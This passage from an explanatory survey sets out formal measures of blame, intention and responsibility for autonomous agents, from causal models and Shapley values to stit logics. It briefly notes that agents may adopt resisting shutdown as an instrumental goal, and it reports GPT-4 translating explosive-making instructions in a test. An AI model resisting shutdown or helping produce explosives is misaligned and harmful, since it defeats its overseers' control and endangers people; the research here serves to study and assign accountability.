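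blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N
```

The extra cost is how much more *a*′ costs the agent than *a*, or 0 if *a*′ costs no more. The definition includes it because people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any action, and a larger *N* makes a high cost reduce blame less. The investigator repeats the calculation for every alternative and takes the highest result.

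In the introduction's model of the junction, waiting for the other car to leave lowers the probability of a crash by 0.19, from 0.20 to 0.01. If waiting costs 1 unit more than going and *N* is 10, the blameworthiness of going is 0.19 × 9/10 = 0.171. If the passenger urgently needs a hospital and waiting costs 8 units more, it is 0.19 × 2/10 = 0.038. (These costs are invented.) If waiting costs nothing extra, the blameworthiness is 0.19, which is the car's scope of agency multiplied by its intention quotient. A car that had little influence and used all of it can therefore have the same blameworthiness as one that had a lot and used little.

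The investigator can again choose whose probabilities to use. For example, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not accept a drunk driver's estimate of the chance of an accident. They also note that if many fishermen overfish, and each has good reason to believe that the others will do so anyway, each has a low degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stocks, even though together they are almost fully blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the group's blame, but leave the details to further research.

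### Intention as the outcome that made the action worthwhile

Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action been unable to affect that outcome. To test this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold the outcome at whatever value the action would have given it and ask whether an alternative is now at least as good for the agent:

```
EU(a)  ≤  EU(a′, with the outcome held as it would be under a)
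```

EU is expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. If the inequality holds, the outcome was what made *a* better than *a*′, so the agent intended to affect it.

For example, suppose a pathological car at the junction gains 500 points for a crash and 50 for a safe crossing, while an impatient car gains 100 points for entering at once and is indifferent to crashes. Both cars enter the junction.

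| Car | Going | Waiting | Waiting, with the crash held as under going | Did it intend to affect whether there was a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 50 = 140 | 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 50 = 54.5 | 140 | Yes |
| Impatient | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

If a crash were equally likely whether or not the car went, the pathological car would have no reason to go, but the impatient car would still go. An agent intends the outcome it values most among those it thinks possible, so the pathological car intended a crash. Both cars have an intention quotient of 1 and, if the costs are equal, the same blameworthiness. Unlike the quotient, the utilities show whether an outcome was an aim or a side effect.

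Sometimes several outcomes have to be considered together. Suppose that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and that either death would be reason enough. If just one death were certain to happen anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to cause the other. The investigator therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the action pointless if they were all certain to happen anyway. The agent intends every outcome in that set, so Louis intends both deaths.

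An agent can also intend an outcome without being blameworthy for it. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a third man, Black, would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. Jones intended the death, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for it is 0, because Smith would have died whatever Jones did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but argue that in reality such a backup is never certain.

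Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on two modeling choices that an opponent in a lawsuit could challenge. One is which variables to include. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits a man whose body stops it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the agent intended to kill him. A car built for insurance fraud needs a collision but not an injury, so its maker's lawyers would insist on separate variables to make the injury count as a side effect.

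The investigator must also choose which alternatives to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue costs him 1, so he saves George, for a utility of 9 instead of 8.5. If the investigator compares saving George only with doing nothing, she finds that he intended to save George. If she also compares it with saving Tom and Jim, she finds that he intended to protect his shoes as well. The group using intention quotients faces the same problem when it decides which policies are reasonable.

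### Intention and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and correct a fault in it. They imagine a recommendation system that gains utility whenever the user watches. The best possible outcome for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system cannot influence. Because the definition is based on the best outcome the agent thinks possible, the system would intend the user to watch only in this case, and not when it shows addictive videos to keep the user awake and watching.

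Ward and colleagues use influence models, which are causal models with separate kinds of variables for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility. They compare whole policies and hold an outcome fixed only in the smallest set of circumstances needed to make another policy just as good. This excludes cases where the user is asleep, because the user would then "watch" under any policy. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot affect.

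The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends all of these, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. Researchers in AI safety call such steps instrumental goals and worry about them because very different final goals may require the same ones, such as resisting shutdown.

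An investigator can sometimes rule out intention from a model's diagram alone. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Arrows lead from his decision to the payout and from the payout to his utility. An arrow also leads from his decision to Alice's car, but none leads from the car to anything he values, so in this model he did not intend to destroy it. A path is not enough to establish intention, because it shows only that the outcome would be intended under some choice of equations and probabilities, which may not be the actual ones.

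This definition of intention is narrow. It implies that someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money does not intend the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues mostly adopt the legal scholar Hal Ashton's list of requirements for a definition suitable for algorithms, but they leave out his requirement that near-certain side effects count as indirectly intended. Under the Model Penal Code, an investigator could address the airliner case by proving knowledge, which depends on the agent's beliefs but not its utilities.

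### A test that needs no utilities

The beliefs and utilities of a trained system are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from an alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

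Ward and colleagues applied the test to other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, the agent's reason for running right. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin, so they intended to get it. A full test would have to hold every relevant combination of outcomes fixed, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

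They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They guaranteed an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, then judged whether the meaning of the reply changed.

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the test, it had intended to make the user seek help.
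- With instructions to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple".
- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then moved on, which is how an agent with an instrumental goal should behave.
- It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused.

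Applied strictly, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised this all along, and naming the explosive led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. Naming C-4 in both versions of the prompt would have separated these effects. The examples are single exchanges meant as demonstrations, so they show how to apply the test but not how often it is right.

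### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Many harms involve more than one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some have no single point of failure, because a system can behave in ways that none of its agents does alone. Researchers often divide responsibility in such cases using the Shapley value from game theory. They imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, measure the difference each makes on joining, and average that difference over all possible joining orders.

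Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. If a car brakes, it may still slide, with a probability of 0.2 for car A and 0.6 for car B. A crash then happens only if both cars fail to stop. Neither car brakes. To measure how much each contributed, Mu and Najib keep the actual behaviour of some cars and let the others do their best to avoid a crash:

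| Cars that behave as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only A (B brakes) | 0.60 |
| Only B (A brakes) | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Car A adds 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 if it joins second, so its responsibility is the average, 0.64. Car B's is 0.24. The two values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

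Car A is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. This is reasonable for judging the decision not to brake, but it means that worse equipment lowers a car's responsibility. If car A's tyres had been as bad as car B's, its responsibility would have fallen to 0.32. An investigator could avoid this by including the choice of tyres as an earlier decision. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a related weakness. An agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by taking additional harmful actions, because these can raise the number of changes needed to avert the harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) aims to remove this weakness.

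The Shapley value can also account for what agents knew. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) distinguish between causal responsibility, which ignores knowledge, and strategic responsibility, which requires that the agents knew enough to prevent the outcome. In the firing squad example, the marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility, but each of the ten has a strategic responsibility of 1/10. Baier et al. deliberately leave out intent.

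They also object to Halpern and Pearl's definition. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, the law would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first, so they see no reason to excuse Billy. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. The bodyguard's friend, an assassin, adds poison only because he has seen the antidote and wants the bodyguard to look good. The man was never in danger, but on Halpern and Pearl's definition the antidote caused his survival. If the example is modelled as a game, where a player's strategy can depend on what others have done, neither player is causally responsible for the survival. Triantafyllou and colleagues built a similar dependence into their own definition and tested it on simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel. When they corrected the standard definitions, the players' degrees of responsibility changed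 by a total of up to 50 per cent with one method of attribution and up to 112 per cent with another.

### Computation and working tools

Even with a complete model, some of these quantities are expensive to compute.

| Quantity | Known cost |
|---|---|
| Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Polynomial in the number of scenarios and actions |
| Intention to bring about an outcome (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Probably a search within a search (the second level of the polynomial hierarchy), but polynomial if only a few outcomes matter to the agent |
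| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | A series of searches within searches; easier if every variable has only two values |
| Whether a given group in a game was responsible (Baier and colleagues) | Polynomial in the size of the game |
| Model checking with degrees of responsibility (Mu and Najib) | A manageable amount of memory (PSPACE), but possibly exponential time |

The Shapley value also requires considering every possible group, and 30 agents form more than a billion groups. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reduces this work. It treats each state or component of a system as a player and identifies which of them could have prevented a particular failure. Trying every group is feasible only up to about 30 players, so the tool starts with large blocks of players and splits only the blocks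 that make a difference.

A test of the tool used a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges and about 1.7 million states, in which some infected samples could come back as clean. In under 30 seconds, the tool assigned a responsibility of 1/2 each to centrifuge 5 and the scheduler. The code for centrifuge 5 contained "≤" where it should have had "=", so it could end a test too early. The scheduler worked correctly and shared the responsibility only because it could have kept samples away from the faulty machine. The figures therefore measure the power to prevent a failure, and an engineer still had to read the code to find out which component was at fault. The tool does not accept models with probabilities or deal with beliefs or intentions.

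### Who supplies the model and the utilities?

All these calculations start from a causal model, which correct probabilities alone do not determine. Suppose that on an icy road, gentle braking and hard braking each stop a car half the time, and a car brakes gently and slides into a pedestrian. In one model, hard braking fails whenever gentle braking fails, so it would not have stopped the car. In another, hard braking works exactly when gentle braking fails, so it would have. Both models match the probabilities, and test drives cannot show which is right, because a car cannot brake both ways on the same occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice of model can therefore significantly affect findings of causation. Blameworthiness avoids this problem because it only compares probabilities before the action.

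Language models raise the same difficulty, since they choose each word partly at random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that an investigator cannot uniquely recover the random values behind a model's text. It also criticises an existing method of reconstructing what the model would have written in other circumstances for always making the original word more likely, even if the new circumstances call for a different meaning.

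*AUDITA* (2026) solves the problem for systems an investigator can rerun exactly. It applies Chockler and Halpern's degrees to the messages agents sent one another and to messages an agent had a duty to send but did not, such as an order to halt. It reports a degree only after rerunning the system with the change in question. This requires fixed random values, recorded versions of all the software, and models with openly available parameters, so the method could not be used on a company's closed system without the company's cooperation.

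Utilities are even harder to establish than equations. The rewards used in training are an obvious source, but they can mislead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) finds it plausible that an agent desires what it is directly rewarded for. However, the first CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting coins but learned to run to the end of the level. An investigator who copied its rewards into a causal model would have concluded that it intended to get the coin, when its behaviour showed the opposite.

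The same paper raises a problem about beliefs. It cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on whose account a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A model-free agent has no model of what its actions cause. The three cars in the soid experiment were model-free because they used Q-learning. Anyone who drew up a causal model for the pathological car would be attributing their own beliefs about crashes to it.

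Researchers can also try to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that does this from records of an agent's movements. To check the result, the researchers change a belief or desire in the system's account of an agent, and the system predicts which goal the agent would then pursue. They then make the same change in the simulated agent and compare the goal it chooses with the prediction. This check is possible only because a simulator lets them set the agent's beliefs and desires directly, which nobody can do with the car in an accident.

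How much this matters depends on whether the disputed outcome is an end or a means. An investigator who assigns 500 points to "crash" has already decided that crashing was one of the car's goals, and the formula's result follows from that decision. If both sides instead agree that the car's maker profits from insurance payouts but dispute whether the crash was intended, the definition lets them ask whether the maker would have chosen the same design had the payout not depended on a crash. Engineers' records and the terms of the insurance could help to answer that. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, treating an outcome as intentional if the algorithm has its structure because that structure causes the outcome. The intention then belongs to the people who designed the algorithm, whom a court can question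 directly.

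## Logics of knowledge, choice and culpability

The causal-model definitions determine blame and intention one case at a time, once someone has supplied the probabilities and utilities. Logicians who study responsibility also want general laws, such as that whoever knowingly brings about a harm brings it about. They write "the agent knowingly brought this about" as a formula with symbols for choice and knowledge, and state axioms for each symbol. A program can then check whether the formula is true in a model of a particular accident, or try to prove it from facts that both parties accept.

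### Intention as choice with commitment

This work derives from Cohen and Levesque's 1990 theory, which defines intention as choice with commitment. The theory uses a modal logic, which is a logic with operators such as "the agent believes that". An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, has chosen to pursue futures in which it is achieved, and will not give up until it believes that it has succeeded or never can. An agent intends an action if its persistent goal is to perform the action while believing that it is about to do so, which excludes doing the right thing by accident.

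An agent is committed to its aims but not to their side effects. If the children near the munitions plant moved to another town and both bombers learned of it, Terror Bomber would change his target, while Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant and leave the town alone. Strategic Bomber therefore has no persistent goal of killing the children.

To judge an agent after the event, an investigator also has to express what its choice ensured and what it could have prevented.

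### One moment, two choices and four histories

Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", has operators for expressing what an agent brings about by choosing. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu set it out in a 2001 book. The logic represents time as a branching tree, in which several complete courses of events, called histories, are still possible at each moment. An agent's choice rules out some histories, but the agent cannot pick one from those that remain, because other agents are choosing too. An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every history that the agent's choice leaves open.

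At the junction, each car has two choices, which gives four histories:

| History | The car | The other car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | goes | drives straight on | crash |
| h2 | goes | turns | no crash |
| h3 | waits | drives straight on | no crash |
| h4 | waits | turns | no crash |

Suppose h1 is what happened. The car did not see to it that there was a crash, because going left h2 open as well. But if it had waited, only h3 and h4 would have remained, and it would have seen to it that there was no crash. So the crash happened and the car could have prevented it:

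```
crash  ∧  ◇[car]¬crash
```

Here [car] stands for "the car sees to it that" and ◇ for "it was possible that". The formula expresses what logicians call passive responsibility, or letting something happen, as opposed to active responsibility, or making it happen. It is also true of the other car, which could have turned, and of the reasonable, the impatient and the pathological car, since all three went.

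To separate them, an investigator can add K, for "the agent knows that". The logic represents an agent's knowledge by the situations that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. Imagine a second moment at which the other car is in a lane from which it can only turn, so that going is perfectly safe. Suppose the reasonable car's sensors cannot distinguish this moment from the real one, while the other two cars' sensors can. Now consider this formula, which means "the car knows that it is not ensuring that there is no crash":

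```
K ¬[car]¬crash
```

It is true of the impatient and pathological cars but not of the reasonable car, which, for all it knows, is at the safe moment.

### Levels of mens rea as kinds of obligation

*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) uses this combination of choice and knowledge to formalise guilty minds. In one example, a train passenger unknowingly carries a fatal disease and infects the person in the next seat. The passenger caused the infection and could have sat elsewhere, but Broersen does not count this as a voluntary guilty act, because the passenger did not know he was infecting anyone.

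Broersen treats each level of mens rea as a different kind of obligation, which an agent violates under a different condition. In the table, "safe" means no crash, and the notation is slightly simplified.

| Level | The agent commits a violation if | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | it does not ensure safety | ¬[a]safe |
| Recklessly | it does not knowingly ensure safety | ¬K[a]safe |
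| Between recklessly and knowingly | it knows that it is not ensuring safety | K¬[a]safe |
| Knowingly | it knowingly ensures a crash | K[a]¬safe |

The reasonable car meets the conditions for strict liability and recklessness when it goes. The impatient and pathological cars also meet the intermediate condition. None of the three cars meets the condition for "knowingly", because none could be sure of a crash.

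The formula for recklessness is odd because an agent can satisfy it without being strictly liable. In law, strict liability is the harsher standard and would apply to everyone whom a recklessness standard covers. Suppose a car goes at the moment when the other car can only turn, but does not know this. It has ensured safety, so it is not strictly liable, yet it counts as reckless because it did not ensure safety *knowingly*. In words, Broersen describes the reckless agent as one who does something that it "knows does not exclude an unlawful outcome", which matches the intermediate formula. That formula is also closer to the Model Penal Code's conscious disregard of a risk.

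Even the intermediate formula does not account for the size of the risk. An agent fails to ensure safety if its choice ends in a crash in at least one history, however improbable, so almost anyone who drives would satisfy the formula. The Code, by contrast, requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable.

Broersen groups negligence with strict liability, because neither depends on what the agent actually knew. They differ only in that people can argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. The paper leaves out purpose, since the logic has no operator for goals.

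### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, added the missing operator, I, for "the agent intends that". They separate three questions. Causal responsibility concerns who brought the outcome about, informational responsibility whether they did so consciously, and motivational responsibility whether they did so intentionally. In the active form, the formulas for an outcome φ are:

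```
causal           [a]φ
informational    K[a]φ
motivational     I[a]φ
```

Read strictly, the last formula is also true of an agent that intends to bring about φ and fails. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, closes this gap by requiring the agent to have brought φ about knowingly as well as intentionally. This later logic also requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome. The passive forms, which suit the junction better, become:

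| Category | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ happened and the agent could have prevented it |
| Informational | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | The agent also knew that it was not preventing φ, and could have prevented φ knowingly |
| Motivational | the informational formula ∧ I¬[a]¬φ | The agent also intended not to prevent φ |

The logic represents an agent's intentions by sets of histories that the agent is aiming at. The agent intends whatever is true throughout one of these sets. Suppose the reasonable and impatient cars aim only at going, while the pathological car aims at h1, the crash. With the sensors described above, the verdicts are:

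| Car | Causal | Informational | Motivational | Intends the crash itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pathological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surprisingly, the impatient car has motivational responsibility. It aims at going, and in every history where it goes, it fails to ensure that there is no crash. Under the definition, it therefore intends not to prevent one. An investigator can still tell the two cars apart by checking whether each intends the crash itself, because the impatient car aims at h2 as much as at h1.

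That remedy fails when the side effect is certain. Strategic Bomber is sure that the children will die if he destroys the plant, so they die in every history he is aiming at. In this logic, he therefore intends their deaths. Cohen and Levesque's commitment requirement avoids this result. A legislator who wants to treat near-certain side effects as intended might prefer the stit version, but a court applying the Model Penal Code would have to distinguish purpose from knowledge.

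The 2022 logic also ranks degrees of blame. Conduct that is both knowing and intentional is the worst, followed by conduct that is knowing but not intentional, then intentional but not knowing, and finally neither. Blame also depends on what the agent ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes what it ought to have done given the facts from what it ought to have done given its information, which can differ if, for example, a car has faulty sensors. Violating only the obligation based on information is more serious than violating only the one based on the facts.

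### From axioms to working tools

Much of this work comes from the REINS project, which Broersen led. CORDIS lists the three questions with which it began:

- Which logical languages can represent an agent's responsibility for what it does alone and together with others?
- How can people reason formally about grades of responsibility and risk relative to a system of norms, such as a body of law?
- How can a computer check responsibilities in complex systems that interact with people?

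For the third question, the researchers planned to translate their logics into others for which fast model checkers and theorem provers exist. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project produced several stit logics for representing responsibility but left the programming to future work. In an announcement of its closing conference, REINS (2018) reports that the goal had shifted from checking artificial agents to understanding the concepts and finding formal models for them.

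The main technical results are axiom systems. Ramírez Abarca (2023) names them as the most important technical contribution of *Logics of Responsibility*, a doctoral thesis at Utrecht. An axiom system should be sound, meaning it proves only formulas that are true in every model, and complete, meaning it proves all of them. One axiom of the logic with intentions is that an agent can know only what its own choice ensures, so a car cannot know what another car is deciding at the same moment. Ramírez Abarca proved that the system is sound. Completeness remained open, except for a variant that drops one axiom and values histories separately for the two kinds of obligation. Ramírez Abarca also left for later the question of whether any program could decide every formula of the logic.

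Other researchers have come closer to a usable tool by using simpler logics. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) designed a procedure for a stit logic with obligations. For any formula, it always finishes and returns either a proof or a countermodel, a situation in which the formula is false. Konstantine Arkoudas and colleagues had automated parts of the same logic in 2005, but their search was not guaranteed to end. In 2021 Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas wrote a model checker that determines whether an agent has a given obligation in a given model.

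Lyon and van Berkel propose using their procedure to work out which duties an agent has in a situation, whether a particular choice would comply with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. Each answer comes with a proof or countermodel that a person can inspect. However, the logic has no operators for knowledge or intention, so the procedure can establish that an agent breached a duty, but not what the agent knew or intended.

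### Automating the doctrine of double effect

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute chose a richer language, even though this meant that some searches might never end. The group's deontic cognitive event calculus combines a standard logical theory of events and their effects with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation.

An ordinary theorem prover can derive contradictions if it treats these operators as ordinary predicates. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe, who owns it. The prover would replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it occurs, and derive that the detective knows that Moe is the killer. The group's program, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each statement about knowledge or intention with a single opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover.

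Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used the calculus to formalise a principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In their version, such an action is permissible if:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its net benefit exceeds some set amount;
- the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
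- the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all.

The formal version leaves out the last condition, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

The program tests whether a harm is a means to a benefit by removing every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the benefit no longer follows from the remaining statements, the harm was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied this test to two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. Without the third person, the agent can still save the two by switching the trolley but not by pushing, so the harm is a means only in the second problem.

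| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| Testing whether the harm is a means | 0.49 seconds | 0.055 seconds |
| Verdict | Permissible | Not permissible |

Proving the conditions about prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together.

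The result of the test for means depends on how the investigator phrases the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test gives unintuitive results when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on the way to delivering its passenger. If the investigator writes the harm as "the pedestrian is injured", the program removes the pedestrian and the passenger still arrives, so the injury counts as a side effect. If she writes it as "the car hits the pedestrian", the program removes the car too and the passenger no longer arrives, so the collision counts as a means of getting there.

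The calculus has no probabilities, so it cannot yet represent a driver who takes a 20 per cent risk. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers have also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and akrasia (acting against one's better judgment). Their paper sketches an algorithm for automating more of the proofs in the calculus.

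### Responsibility over time

The stit examples so far concern a single choice, but most software agents follow a strategy that covers many choices. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines responsibility for strategies, using a logic with operators such as "next" and "eventually". It distinguishes attribution, which happens after the event, from anticipation, in which an agent works out beforehand what it might become responsible for.

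They also define a stricter form of passive responsibility. In their example, a robot looks after a plant that should get water exactly once a day. The robot waters it in the morning and it rains in the evening, so the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible, because doing nothing would have given the right result. But it has an excuse, since doing nothing would have been worse if it had not rained. Its responsibility is *inexcusable* only if some other strategy would have avoided the bad outcome and done at least as well whatever the weather.

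This category fits the way people judge decisions made under uncertainty. At the junction, though, it makes going inexcusable for any car, however good its reasons for relying on the signal, because waiting avoids a crash whatever the other car does. An investigator could avoid this by defining the bad outcome as "a crash or a late arrival". Cano Córdoba and colleagues face the same decision about excessive caution when they exclude unreasonably slow cars.

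*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) describes how agents can choose plans by anticipating their responsibility for the outcome. In its example, a car approaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both move at once, they collide. A car whose goal is to avoid any responsibility for a collision will wait. If both cars reason this way, they will not crash, even if they cannot communicate, but they will not cross either unless they also have the goal of arriving.

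*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds time to a stit logic with obligations and proves that the resulting logic is complete and decidable. Its language can express lasting duties, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid, and legal powers, which are abilities to change what people owe one another. For example, someone offered a phone at a set price can accept, and then owes the money while the seller owes the phone.

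### When nobody could have prevented it

Definitions based on what an agent could have prevented may leave nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine two factories on a river. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms kill the fish. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither could have saved the fish by holding back, so neither is responsible. (Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a responsibility of 1/2.)

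The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn and the second knows what the first has done. If factory A holds back and factory B dumps, B could have saved the fish and is responsible. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped. But by holding back, A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if each of *n* agents acts once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*. They point out that traffic law already works this way. Priority rules determine which driver decides last, so that after a collision, one of the drivers could have prevented it.

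Jiang and Naumov assign blame to individuals where others would blame the group. With three such factories, if A does not dump and then B and C both do, B and C could have saved the fish by acting together. Group responsibility covers both, so each can blame the other, whereas second-order responsibility falls on B alone.

Mu and Najib study how agents would behave if they cared about their share of responsibility. They extend a logic of strategies and probabilities with an operator for an agent's degree of responsibility. They show how to compute stable combinations of strategies, in which no agent can do better by changing its own balance between reward and responsibility.

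All these problems are solvable in principle, but some of them need enormous amounts of computation in the worst case:

| Problem | Known cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a basic stit formula can be true, with one agent | NP-complete (a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one may take exponential time) |
| The same with several agents | NEXPTIME-complete (even checking a solution may take exponential time) |
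| The same with operators for time, but none for the whole group | 2EXPTIME-complete (the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential) |
| Passive responsibility for the result of a plan (Parker and colleagues) | NP-complete |
| Passive responsibility under a strategy (De Giacomo and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete in the length of the outcome's formula, but 2EXPTIME-complete in that of the environment's |
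| Inexcusable passive responsibility (De Giacomo and colleagues) | 2EXPTIME-complete in both |
| Whether responsibility up to order *d* leaves no gap (Jiang and Naumov) | Complete for level 2*d* + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, so each further order adds two levels |
| Stable strategies that weigh reward against responsibility (Mu and Najib) | Within PSPACE, for outcomes that agents want to reach or avoid |

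The figures are less discouraging for an accident inquiry than they look. In De Giacomo and colleagues' results, the computation required grows only polynomially with the size of the agent's strategy. It grows steeply with the size of the formulas for the outcome and the environment, but an outcome such as "there is no crash" takes only a short formula.

### Who writes the premises?

A critic can object that the person who writes the model by hand has already decided the verdict. In the trolley simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord included a statement that the agent ought to save the two people. One of the calculus's rules turns an obligation that the agent believes it has into an intention. The program therefore used a statement the researchers had supplied to prove that the agent intended to save them. The researchers would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more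 basic premises, but experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save. The verdicts on the three cars have the same weakness, because the reasonable car would also become informationally responsible if the modeler gave it sensors that could tell the two moments apart.

The objection is correct about the trolley simulations, but it applies to any deductive argument, including a lawyer's. A formal proof at least has to list its premises. If a proof fails, a procedure like Lyon and van Berkel's produces a countermodel, which describes a situation where all the premises are true and the accusation is false. The accuser then knows what evidence is missing, which in the junction case might be a sensor record of whether the car had detected the other car's lane.

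Investigators can also take some premises from better sources than their own judgment. A solver can prove what a program would have done if it had received a different signal, and a BDI agent's memory contains its beliefs and intentions. The final report on REINS recommends tracing responsibility for harm through the mechanisms that form a system's intentions to the people who designed those mechanisms, but adds that this presupposes a symbolic approach to programming AI.

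For other systems, the premise about intention is the hardest to supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driving systems with the same utilities and the same available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The doctrine of double effect permits this only for the system that has not learned to like killing dogs. An investigator needs access to the systems' intentions to apply the doctrine, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a complete black box is impossible to verify. The investigator could ask the system to report its intentions, but the proof would then depend on the system's honesty.

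## The case for accountability without machine states of mind

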